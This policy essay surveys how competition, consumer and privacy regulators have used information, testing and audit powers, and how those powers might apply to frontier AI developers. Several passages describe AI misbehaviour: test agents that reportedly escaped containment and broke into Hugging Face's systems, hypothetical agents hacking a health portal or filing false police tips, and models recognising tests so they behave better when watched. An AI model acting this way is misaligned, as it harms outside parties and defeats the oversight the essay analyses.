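The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gave the CMA many of the same powers for its new regime covering the most powerful technology firms. The CMA can access information (section 71), interview people (section 72), enter premises (sections 74 and 75) and require an expert report (section 79). Section 80 covers preserving evidence.

Section 69, in the *Digital Markets* part of the act, goes further by letting the CMA require a company to generate information it does not have and keep data it would otherwise discard. The CMA can also order the company to perform a specified test or demonstration, or to treat some or all users differently from usual. This last power in effect lets the CMA order a live trial. It could, for example, make a search engine show 2% of its users a page without its own shopping box and report where they clicked.

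An ordinary information demand may not produce the evidence an agency needs, because the company may never have run the relevant experiment. When the CMA wanted tests of Google's Privacy Sandbox, it relied on Google's commitments and on other companies volunteering results. A section 69 order would solve this problem by letting the CMA choose the question and the measurements. The company would still run the trial, so the CMA would have to check that the company followed its instructions.

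Section 69 has been in force since January 2025, but the CMA does not seem to have announced any order to vary a service or run a test. The power also applies only to the digital markets regime, under which the CMA designated Google and Apple in October 2025. A hotel site of ordinary size would be unlikely to qualify for designation, and the CMA could not use section 69 to order the trial in a normal consumer protection case against it.

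### Explaining a ranking from its past results

Agencies without such powers may have only a system's past outputs. A common workaround is to train a second model to imitate the system, then study the imitation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) showed why this is risky. It used several imitations to repeat an audit of Amazon's product rankings that The Markup, a news organisation, had carried out. Two of them each predicted Amazon's results with 69% accuracy but differed on which product features mattered most. Amazon could therefore dismiss an unwelcome finding as a quirk of the imitation.

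Their alternative asks how much knowing each feature helps to predict the system's output:

estimated output = F(points for feature 1 + points for feature 2 + … + G)

G is the starting score when no features are known, and F converts the total score into a probability. Suppose a hotel with unknown features has a 10% chance of appearing in the hotel site's top three, so G = −2.2. If a high commission adds 1.4 points, the total becomes −0.8 and the chance rises to 31%. The method learns the points from past results while repeatedly hiding random features, so that the estimate stays useful when only some features are known.

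On the Amazon data, this method and The Markup's imitation both ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important feature. The new method also found that it mattered whether Amazon itself was the seller, which the imitations missed. The method uses only real results, so a company would also find it harder to evade with a system that behaves well on artificial test inputs. The researchers tested this on models that hid their reliance on race or gender. Their method identified the hidden feature in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, while two standard methods exceeded 5% in only one experiment.

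However, a feature can help predict a ranking without causing it. If hotels in the city centre pay more commission and customers prefer the centre, commission will look important even on a site that ignores it. Adding location to the analysis would help, but investigators can add only the features they know about and can measure. They would also need the commission rates and results from quick bookers, which could come from volunteers or the site's logs. The method is probably most useful for justifying a demand for access, because investigators could then rerun the ranking with equal commissions to see whether commission was the cause.

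## Agencies face the AI developers, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no agency in the United States or Europe was responsible for overseeing companies that build general-purpose AI models. The Digital Services Act had just become law, but its access powers covered platforms and search engines. Agencies that wanted to act had to use privacy, deception and competition laws written with other businesses in mind.

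In April 2023 the FTC, the CFPB, the EEOC and the Justice Department's civil rights division issued a joint statement that existing law covered automated systems. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said there was no exemption for AI. The agencies were mainly concerned with discrimination. They warned that skewed training data can cause it and that developers often don't know how customers will use their systems. Federal agencies have since largely abandoned disparate impact, and have acted against AI developers over issues other than discrimination.

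### The FTC's demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) quotes the demand's stated subject, which covered privacy, data security and "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". A chatbot can cause reputational harm by falsely accusing a real person of a crime.

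The FTC asked how OpenAI trained its models, assessed their risks and monitored them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, it also requested every advertisement or public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products, every disclosure about their limitations, and any research into what consumers understood about them. These records would let investigators compare what customers expected with what the company knew.

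Even with all this, the reputational claim would have been hard to bring as a deception case. A person ChatGPT falsely calls a criminal may never have used it or seen an advertisement for it, in which case OpenAI has not misled them about a purchase. The FTC would probably have had to argue unfairness instead and show a substantial injury that the person could not avoid.

The FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or the end of the investigation in the three years since. Agencies often close investigations without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether the staff found a violation.

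### Two compulsory studies

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about cloud computing companies' large investments in AI developers. *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (Caffarra, 2024) reports that Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, another $1 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The companies had structured these deals as minority stakes, so they did not have to notify competition authorities as they would for an acquisition.

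Caffarra argued that such deals gave the largest technology companies an early look at the research of companies that might replace them, and some influence over its direction. She doubted that ordinary competition law could do much about this soon, because an authority usually has to prove market power first and the market was young. The FTC can issue a 6(b) order without proving market power.

FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025, the same day as the first findings on pricing vendors. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of the developers' revenue and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and that developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could expose sensitive information to a partner that was also a competitor.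 They did not allege that any deal was illegal.

Britain's CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership as a merger. It accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but found that this had not become control.

The second study concerns companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking mainly about the chatbots' effects on children and what the companies did to protect them. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings. Andrew Ferguson, who launched this study as chairman, had objected to the early release of the pricing findings, so he may be waiting for a complete report.

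### The states

State attorneys general have been more willing to accuse developers in public. Most state consumer laws resemble the FTC Act, but many also allow penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot get. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies over harm to children who used its chatbots. Florida opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI in April, and later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the same month as that suit, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its advertising, its data practices and its treatment of minors, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. They did not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing in the subpoena, which came five days after the company disclosed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

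The Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent a separate subpoena in August under the state's consumer protection law. It defines "OpenAI" as six named entities, including the non-profit foundation, along with their employees, subsidiaries and affiliates. A broad definition can prevent omissions like the one that occurred when Facebook's reviewer left out companies Facebook had bought, on the grounds that the FTC's order covered only Facebook.

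None of these state actions appears to have produced a judgment yet.

### Italy's ban and the fine that a court annulled

The fastest and most thorough case came from a privacy regulator, Italy's Garante. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante learned of it from the press, according to its decision (Garante Privacy, 2024). Ten days after the breach it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and added an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

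The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million for violating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had not identified a legal basis for training models on personal data, had explained its use of data poorly and had launched without a way to check users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. The Garante now ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

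On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that Italy no longer had the right to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country deals with that country's regulator for its activities across the EU. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. It set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised that company as OpenAI's EU base. Italy's regulator, the Garante, had opened its formal proceedings against OpenAI about three weeks earlier.

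The Garante sent Ireland its files on violations that were still going on, but kept the files on violations it considered to have ended before February 2024. The judge rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion was mainly about continuing violations. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the aim was to have one clear rule for everybody.

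A clear rule helps a company that would otherwise face more than two dozen regulators, but this one may leave some conduct with no regulator at all. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, two legal specialists whose analysis PPC Land (2026) summarises, note that the court never held that Ireland could punish what happened before February 2024. For example, OpenAI did not report the breach within the required 72 hours, and that deadline passed on 23 March 2023, a day before its Irish company existed. Christakis and Monga also warn that other developers could launch without an EU base, see which countries open cases, and then move to a country of their choice before anyone reaches a decision.

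As of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal the annulment of its fine to Italy's highest court, and no appeal ruling appears to have followed. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023, and several passed their files to Ireland's regulator. By March 2026 none of the four had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. The Garante's fine had been the only such decision in Europe.

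The emergency ban therefore achieved more than the fine. Ireland's regulator has also got results without fining anyone. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both interventions quickly changed products in use, but neither produced a ruling on whether the training was lawful, so the next developer can argue the point again.

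In July 2026 Italy's Garante fined a smaller company, Character Technologies, €158,000 over its privacy notice, protection of minors and age checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The Garante also found that the company had been late in appointing an EU representative. Only companies without an EU base need one, so there was probably no lead regulator to take over the case.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

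In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies when a state requires companies to alter a model's truthful outputs. On 1 July 2026 the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The new theory concerns the goals a company designs into its model, whereas the FTC's earlier cases about false AI claims concerned products that did not work as advertised.

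The FTC begins its argument with marketing, quoting Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking", according to PPC Land (2026). People now rely on such systems for medical and financial questions, and the FTC cites a figure that more than 90% of users do not check the answers. If a company deliberately trains its model to put another aim ahead of accuracy and doesn't tell users, the FTC thinks it has probably misled them about something important. The FTC does not treat mistakes that come from the technology's limits as misleading.

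The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2026). A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

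The FTC then applies this to Colorado, whose revised AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC says the law could make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems (Inside Privacy, 2026). Suppose a recruiter asks a model to rank fifty applicants and expects a ranking based only on qualifications, but the developer, worried about liability in Colorado, has trained the model to even out the results for men and women. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived her, and trying to comply with Colorado's law is no defence. The FTC adds that federal law overrides conflicting state laws.

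Critics have attacked nearly every step. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three campaigning organisations, argue that there is no unaltered model to return to. In the first stage of training, a model learns statistical patterns in text, but it is still not much use for answering questions. Developers then train it further, often on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and those judgements reflect values. The organisations also argue that "accuracy" has a clear meaning for a program that reads medical scans, because its results can be checked against known diagnoses, but not for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes much the same complaint.

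This is a strong objection to a general duty of accuracy. It is weaker against the FTC's example, because some questions have a correct answer, and a developer that advertised accuracy while training its model to answer them incorrectly would be misleading people in a fairly ordinary way.

The three groups' other main objection is constitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected speech, and the groups argue that a developer's choices about its model deserve the same protection. They ask what people would think if an agency required newspapers to print a disclaimer whenever it judged that editors had put ideology ahead of accuracy. They also object that the FTC's examples, which include "so-called 'equity'", all come from one side of a political argument. A later commission could use the same theory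 against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science.

In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news itself, according to Keith Fentonmiller's Techdirt article *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Fentonmiller adds that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer. He also asks how the policy would treat Truthly, a chatbot that advertises its Catholic outlook and also claims to tell the truth.

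NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* challenges the FTC's assumption that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. The evidence from lending is mixed and does not support the assumption as a general rule, so the effect on accuracy has to be measured for each model. One of the less discriminatory models that monitors built for Upstart predicted defaults as well as the original did, while another that reduced discrimination further did noticeably worse.

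The claim to override Colorado's law looks like the weakest part. Section 5 of the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law, so the FTC has to show that the two conflict, which usually means that a company cannot obey both. But the FTC also says that a company may pursue other aims if it discloses them clearly. A developer could therefore adjust its model for Colorado, disclose the change, and comply with both laws. No court has yet ruled on the argument.

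Like the FTC's proposal on personalised pricing, this statement would not be binding. To prove deception in a particular case, the FTC would need a developer's training objectives and its instructions to the model. The three groups worry that a vague threat can be enough to make companies change their products, so the FTC may never need to prove anything. The FTC's record of settlements gives them some reason to think so. Developers also face opposing pressure from Colorado, whose attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

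### New duties in New York and Europe

New York gave oversight of AI developers to the Department of Financial Services, which had investigated the Apple Card. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments, which they passed in 2026. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers must publish how they manage the risk of catastrophic harm and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. A new office in the department will receive the reports and can write rules. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

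The department has experience examining banks, but the act relies mainly on what developers publish and report about themselves. The penalties are also small for these companies. OpenAI's planned share sale would reportedly value it at up to $1 trillion, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than a $3 million penalty.

The EU's powers are much stronger. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, including a duty to document how they train their models. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale in August 2025, a delay that matters less as they replace those models.

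The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91). When these are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through an API or to the source code (Article 92). It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading information (Article 101).

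An evaluation under Article 92 would let the AI Office test a system with its own questions, which most agencies in the earlier cases could not do. But the office has had little time to use these powers. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act 28 months after the first platforms came under the strictest duties. At that pace, the first fine against a model developer would come in December 2028. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, but only some of them oversee models because the office also promotes AI research and investment.

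National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI, and some governments have given this work to consumer agencies. Ireland named its Competition and Consumer Protection Commission as one of 15 responsible authorities in September 2025. That month the French government proposed that its consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate coordinate enforcement in France. These agencies can check products that contain AI, but only the European Commission supervises the general-purpose models they are built on.

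### Incidents that only the developer can see

Developers also sell agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent could do harm that no authority hears about, for example by breaking into a government health insurance portal while working on a task.

Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, which works when that organisation notices the intrusion. In this example the government would hold the data, but the developer would have the records of its agent's actions. If the government noticed nothing, officials could not start investigating until the developer told them.

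Suppose a developer tests a model with live internet access, and the model submits a false tip to a police website. Police staff might delete the tip as spam without learning where it came from.

Even if the police traced the tip, they would have no authority over how the developer tests its models. Laws against false reports generally apply only to a person who knew the report was false. The FTC's deception test would also fit poorly, because the police would not have bought anything from the developer or relied on its advertising.

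New York's reporting rule would probably not help either. It is aimed at much more serious harm than a spam message, and its 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer determines that an incident has happened, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report on time.

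## Which powers, skills and failures carry over to AI developers

Agents that OpenAI was testing once escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the investigators had to keep to seven questions settled in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law on advanced AI did not require the company to report the breach, because it covers only a narrow set of incidents outside evaluations.

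To prevent something like this, an overseer would have to know about a model before its release and see how the company uses it internally. It would need to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also have to work quickly, since developers replace their models every few months.

Harms that are rare but very large are the hardest to deal with. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost is $100 million a year, so removing the risk is worth up to that much annually. But if the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to spend only $20 million a year. There is also a 99% chance that nothing happens in ten years, in which case a regulator that waits for complaints would see the same clean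 record at a careful company and a careless one.

Judged by these requirements, the agencies' powers differ a lot in how well they carry over:

| Power | What it achieved | Fit with advanced AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular examination | Lenders built testing teams but kept many models with known disparities | Good, if the law requires examinations and examiners can order changes |
| Compulsory information orders | The FTC obtained pricing vendors' documents but published little | Good, if companies must keep records and answer repeatedly |
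| Agreed numerical targets | Meta made the delivery of housing ads less skewed | Good for monitoring and security, poor for dangerous abilities |
| Orders to run a test | Britain's CMA has apparently not used its power yet | Potentially very good |
| Standing rules | Airlines dropped openly biased displays and found subtler ones | Fair, if officials can revise the rules often |
| Suing after harm | Some large fines and refunds, often years later | Poor for rare, very large harms |
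| Model deletion orders | Companies reported deletions that the FTC could hardly check | Poor once other people have copies |
| Reviewers the company chooses | PwC missed Facebook's largest privacy failure | Poor, unless someone else selects and pays them |

### Examinations, information orders and targets

Regular examination is the strongest candidate to carry over because it doesn't depend on a victim or a complaint. Examiners can read a developer's internal test results, question its engineers, and look at how staff use a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Lenders covered by fair lending law said they tested their models mostly because of examiners, and regular visits would probably lead AI developers to do the same.

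The comparison with lending has limits. A credit model has one use and can hurt only the people it scores, so examiners know which outcomes to measure. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so examiners would do better to check how the company tests its models, protects them from theft and controls its own AI agents than to try to check every use.

It helps regulators that there are few companies to supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs, its term for the companies building the most advanced models. Placing a resident team of 20 at each would take about 100 people, fewer than the 140 the European Commission planned for its AI Office. At the FTC's total budget per employee, the teams would cost a little over $30 million a year, though people able to test such models would probably cost much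 more.

Examinations would need a firmer legal basis than they have had in lending. The CFPB was able to close 83% of its examinations because the decision was largely its own. Examiners would also need to know in advance which results should delay a release. Banking regulators never said how large a disparity was too large, and lenders responded with memos defending the models they already had. Examiners should rotate between companies too, because those who spend years at one may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there.

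A compulsory information order would suit questions that only developers can answer, such as how much of their research is now done by their own models. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre track this, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

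Answers go out of date quickly, so a regulator would have to ask the same questions every few months, using the same definitions. Developers would have to keep the logs behind their answers, since Meta could not show how well its sampling software had worked before it started saving the data. Officials would also need a power like the CMA's to order tests, because companies may not have run the ones that officials need. A deadline for publishing the answers without trade secrets would also help, since the FTC does not appear to have produced a final report from either of its first two studies, on pricing software and companion chatbots.

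Numerical targets worked at Meta because both sides had agreed on a formula and the reviewer could recalculate the result. Developers could accept similar targets for things they can count, such as how much of their agents' activity a monitoring program checks. But a developer could meet such a target without monitoring its riskiest sessions, just as Meta could have exempted the ads that most people saw. If it ran ten million agent sessions a month and had to monitor 99.9% of them, it could leave 10,000 unmonitored, and those might be the ones with access to its most sensitive systems. The target should give more weight to sessions in which an agent could do more damage.

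Targets work less well for dangerous abilities. There is no agreed measure of how much a model helps someone make a weapon. A developer can also improve the score without making the model safer, by training its next model on problems that resemble the test.

### Where the old powers fit badly

Lawsuits are slow even when the harm is clear. The Google Shopping case took almost fifteen years, and an AI developer would replace its model many times in that period. If a harm might happen only once, a regulator may also have no earlier case to learn from.

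The FTC Act's tests concern consumers, so they also fit badly when AI agents break into another company's systems. The FTC could try to extend the unfairness test to businesses and bystanders, but courts have become less receptive to such arguments. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Court also expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a major policy question (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

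The deception test has one remaining use, which is to enforce the promises developers publish about how they test and protect their models. If a company promises to test each model's hacking ability before release and then skips the test, it has made a false statement, much as Facebook did about privacy. The FTC could demand the test records and compare them with the promise. But a company can avoid this kind of case by promising less.

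People who favour liability argue that it gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to know which precautions are needed. That is an advantage when the companies have so much of the expertise. But bankruptcy limits what a company can pay, so liability for the largest harms would probably have to come with compulsory insurance. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on one blueprint for regulating these companies, called liability the hardest part to pin down.

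Reviewers that a company chooses and pays have a poor record, from PwC at Facebook to the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Guidehouse did better at Meta, mainly because it had a precise formula to check, but it depended on Meta to explain a fault in Meta's software. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

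*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers can pick any auditor and set the terms, the new audits may look a lot like the six days at OpenAI.

### Models that recognise a test

The earlier algorithms treated inspectors and customers alike unless someone had programmed them to do otherwise. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, gave diesel cars software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An advanced AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and may then behave better in a scenario that looks artificial than it would in real use.

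This makes a clean test result harder to interpret, which was already difficult for rare harms. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time (3 ÷ 1,000). A 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures over ten million uses. To show that the true rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

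Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for an AI developer would be for a regulator to read the logs of what the developer's agents did on ordinary tasks, or to replay real tasks so that nothing about them looks like a test. Both require inside access. Looking inside the model may help too. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which auditors had to find a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not.

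Most of the people best able to check AI developers work for those developers, which also own the computers and the unreleased models. Even the CMA's technical unit has had only about 50 people. But Hunt attracted applicants to it partly by offering data they could see nowhere else, and a government evaluator could similarly offer access to unreleased models. It would probably still have to recruit many people from the developers, so it would need rules to keep them from testing a former employer's models.

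### How much an auditor needs to see

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access against two other resources: the number of questions an auditor can ask the model and the computing power available to analyse the answers. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform audits with different combinations of the three resources. If two combinations gave equally good audits, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

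The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and allowed the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. Sampling error would be expected to produce this result, since a gap measured on a few dozen people can easily be due to chance.

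The second task was to catch a developer cheating. An auditor might ask how a model scores a Black applicant, and the company might send back the score of a white applicant with the same finances. The score alone would look plausible. Access to the inside of the model was decisive here, and the layers nearest the input helped most, probably because they still carry the applicant's details and would show a mismatch.

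In the third task, the probes had to distinguish lies from honest replies by four large language models. Access to just one of a model's internal layers produced most of the improvement, and further layers added little. On kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

These experiments are simpler than a real audit. The first two tasks used tiny models, and the researchers could train their probes because they already knew the right answers, which a real auditor would not. The results show only what these probes could achieve, so a better method might need less. Still, the pattern fits the agencies' experience. Outsiders measured the skew in Meta's ads by buying many ads, without seeing any code, while the Korean authority needed company emails to argue about Naver's motives. An agency checking for discrimination could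 reasonably accept less access in return for many more queries, but one worried that a company or its model might be deceiving it should insist on inside access.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues ask what an audit would have to include before outsiders could rely on it. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

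The levels are useful because "audit" has meant anything from Guidehouse recalculating coverage to EY accepting users' stated ages. If a law required only an annual audit, a company could comply by buying a weak one. A law that specified the level would prevent this, although nobody has yet shown that the highest level is achievable at a company with thousands of staff and constantly changing models.

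### Who should do the work

Some lawyers and officials think existing agencies are enough to regulate AI. Four US federal agencies took roughly this view in 2023, when they declared that their laws already covered it. Existing agencies can act now, whereas a new regulator needs a statute, a budget and staff. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks under an ordinary privacy law. Existing agencies also know their fields, and a bank supervisor understands lending better than an AI specialist would.

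This argument is good for products sold to the public but much weaker for what happens inside a developer, because each agency handles one kind of harm and none is responsible for an AI agent that escapes during testing. The agencies have also lost staff and legal protection. Besides ending deference, the Supreme Court held in *Jarkesy* (2024) that agencies must bring certain civil penalty cases in federal court, where the company can have a jury, instead of deciding the cases themselves.

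Others want a new specialist regulator. A 2023 Senate framework proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them (Office of Sen. Blumenthal). In September 2026, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A single body could compare all the developers, notice when one skips a test that the others run, and build skills that no agency has now.

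An AI regulator could come under political control. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has had much less power to protect the head of a regulator from dismissal. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A regulator under that kind of pressure could treat a favoured company leniently or delay a rival's model.

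Caputo thinks the expertise that makes an agency effective also makes it hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand what it is doing. He argues that the Supreme Court has tried to restore accountability in ways that make agencies less able to do their work. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the regulator's duties into law and letting states and private parties act when the regulator does not, as Massachusetts did with Earnest.

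In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes, under government supervision. They could pay higher salaries than a government agency can and change their methods without waiting for a new rule.

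Andrew Freedman, who runs the pro-verification group Fathom, makes a similar case for independent verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" (Capitol Releases). OpenAI has also backed a measure that would require third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

This plan works only if the government can tell whether a private regulator is succeeding. It can do that for harms that happen every week, but for a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, a lax regulator and a strict one would look identical for decades. Private regulators would also have very few customers. With five developers, a regulator that loses one client loses a fifth of its possible market, which gives it a strong reason to accommodate its clients.

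Some of this is fixable. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and handle their funding, so that they would not rely on the companies they assess. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a private market is worth building for so few companies, and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent. It adds that a requirement to pass a federal test would only be as strong as the agency's staff and tools. That seems only partly right to me, because developers would also have to keep the tests' terms from being negotiated away.

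In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examine disclosure, registration, licensing and audits, and doubt that any of them is ready. They argue that proposals often do not match the harms they are supposed to prevent. Some aims also conflict, such as protecting privacy and checking for bias, which requires data on race. They say the government is short of technical staff and the field has no agreed measures of safety or fairness, and they recommend checking whether a rule is feasible before adopting it.

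Much of the agencies' record supports the skeptics, including New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's yearly audits. But many of the difficulties they raise come from regulating AI in general. If rules cover only about five AI developers, officials hardly need a registry to find them, and a licensing rule does not have to cover every small firm that uses a model. The skeptics' objection about measures is harder to answer, because it took a lawsuit and months of negotiation to agree on one formula for housing ads, and that formula still had gaps.

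### The bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, but none had become law. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft.

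| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Registered evaluators, with no licence |
| Approval before release | No | Yes | Models must meet federal standards | No |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Federal government | Commerce Secretary | Government, if it persuades a court |
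| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Would override some |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the fullest public account of the FRONTIER Act, describes the July version. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time, a clear improvement on the terms OpenAI's investigators had. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

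Under the revised bill, the developer would still choose its verifier, as Facebook did, but the government would license the verifiers and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on their independence. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, without a numerical threshold. Fifty years of experience with fair lending suggest that companies would respond to such a test by writing long memos. The bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

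The July version also let officials raise the thresholds for coverage but did not mention lowering them. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that bring a developer under the act.

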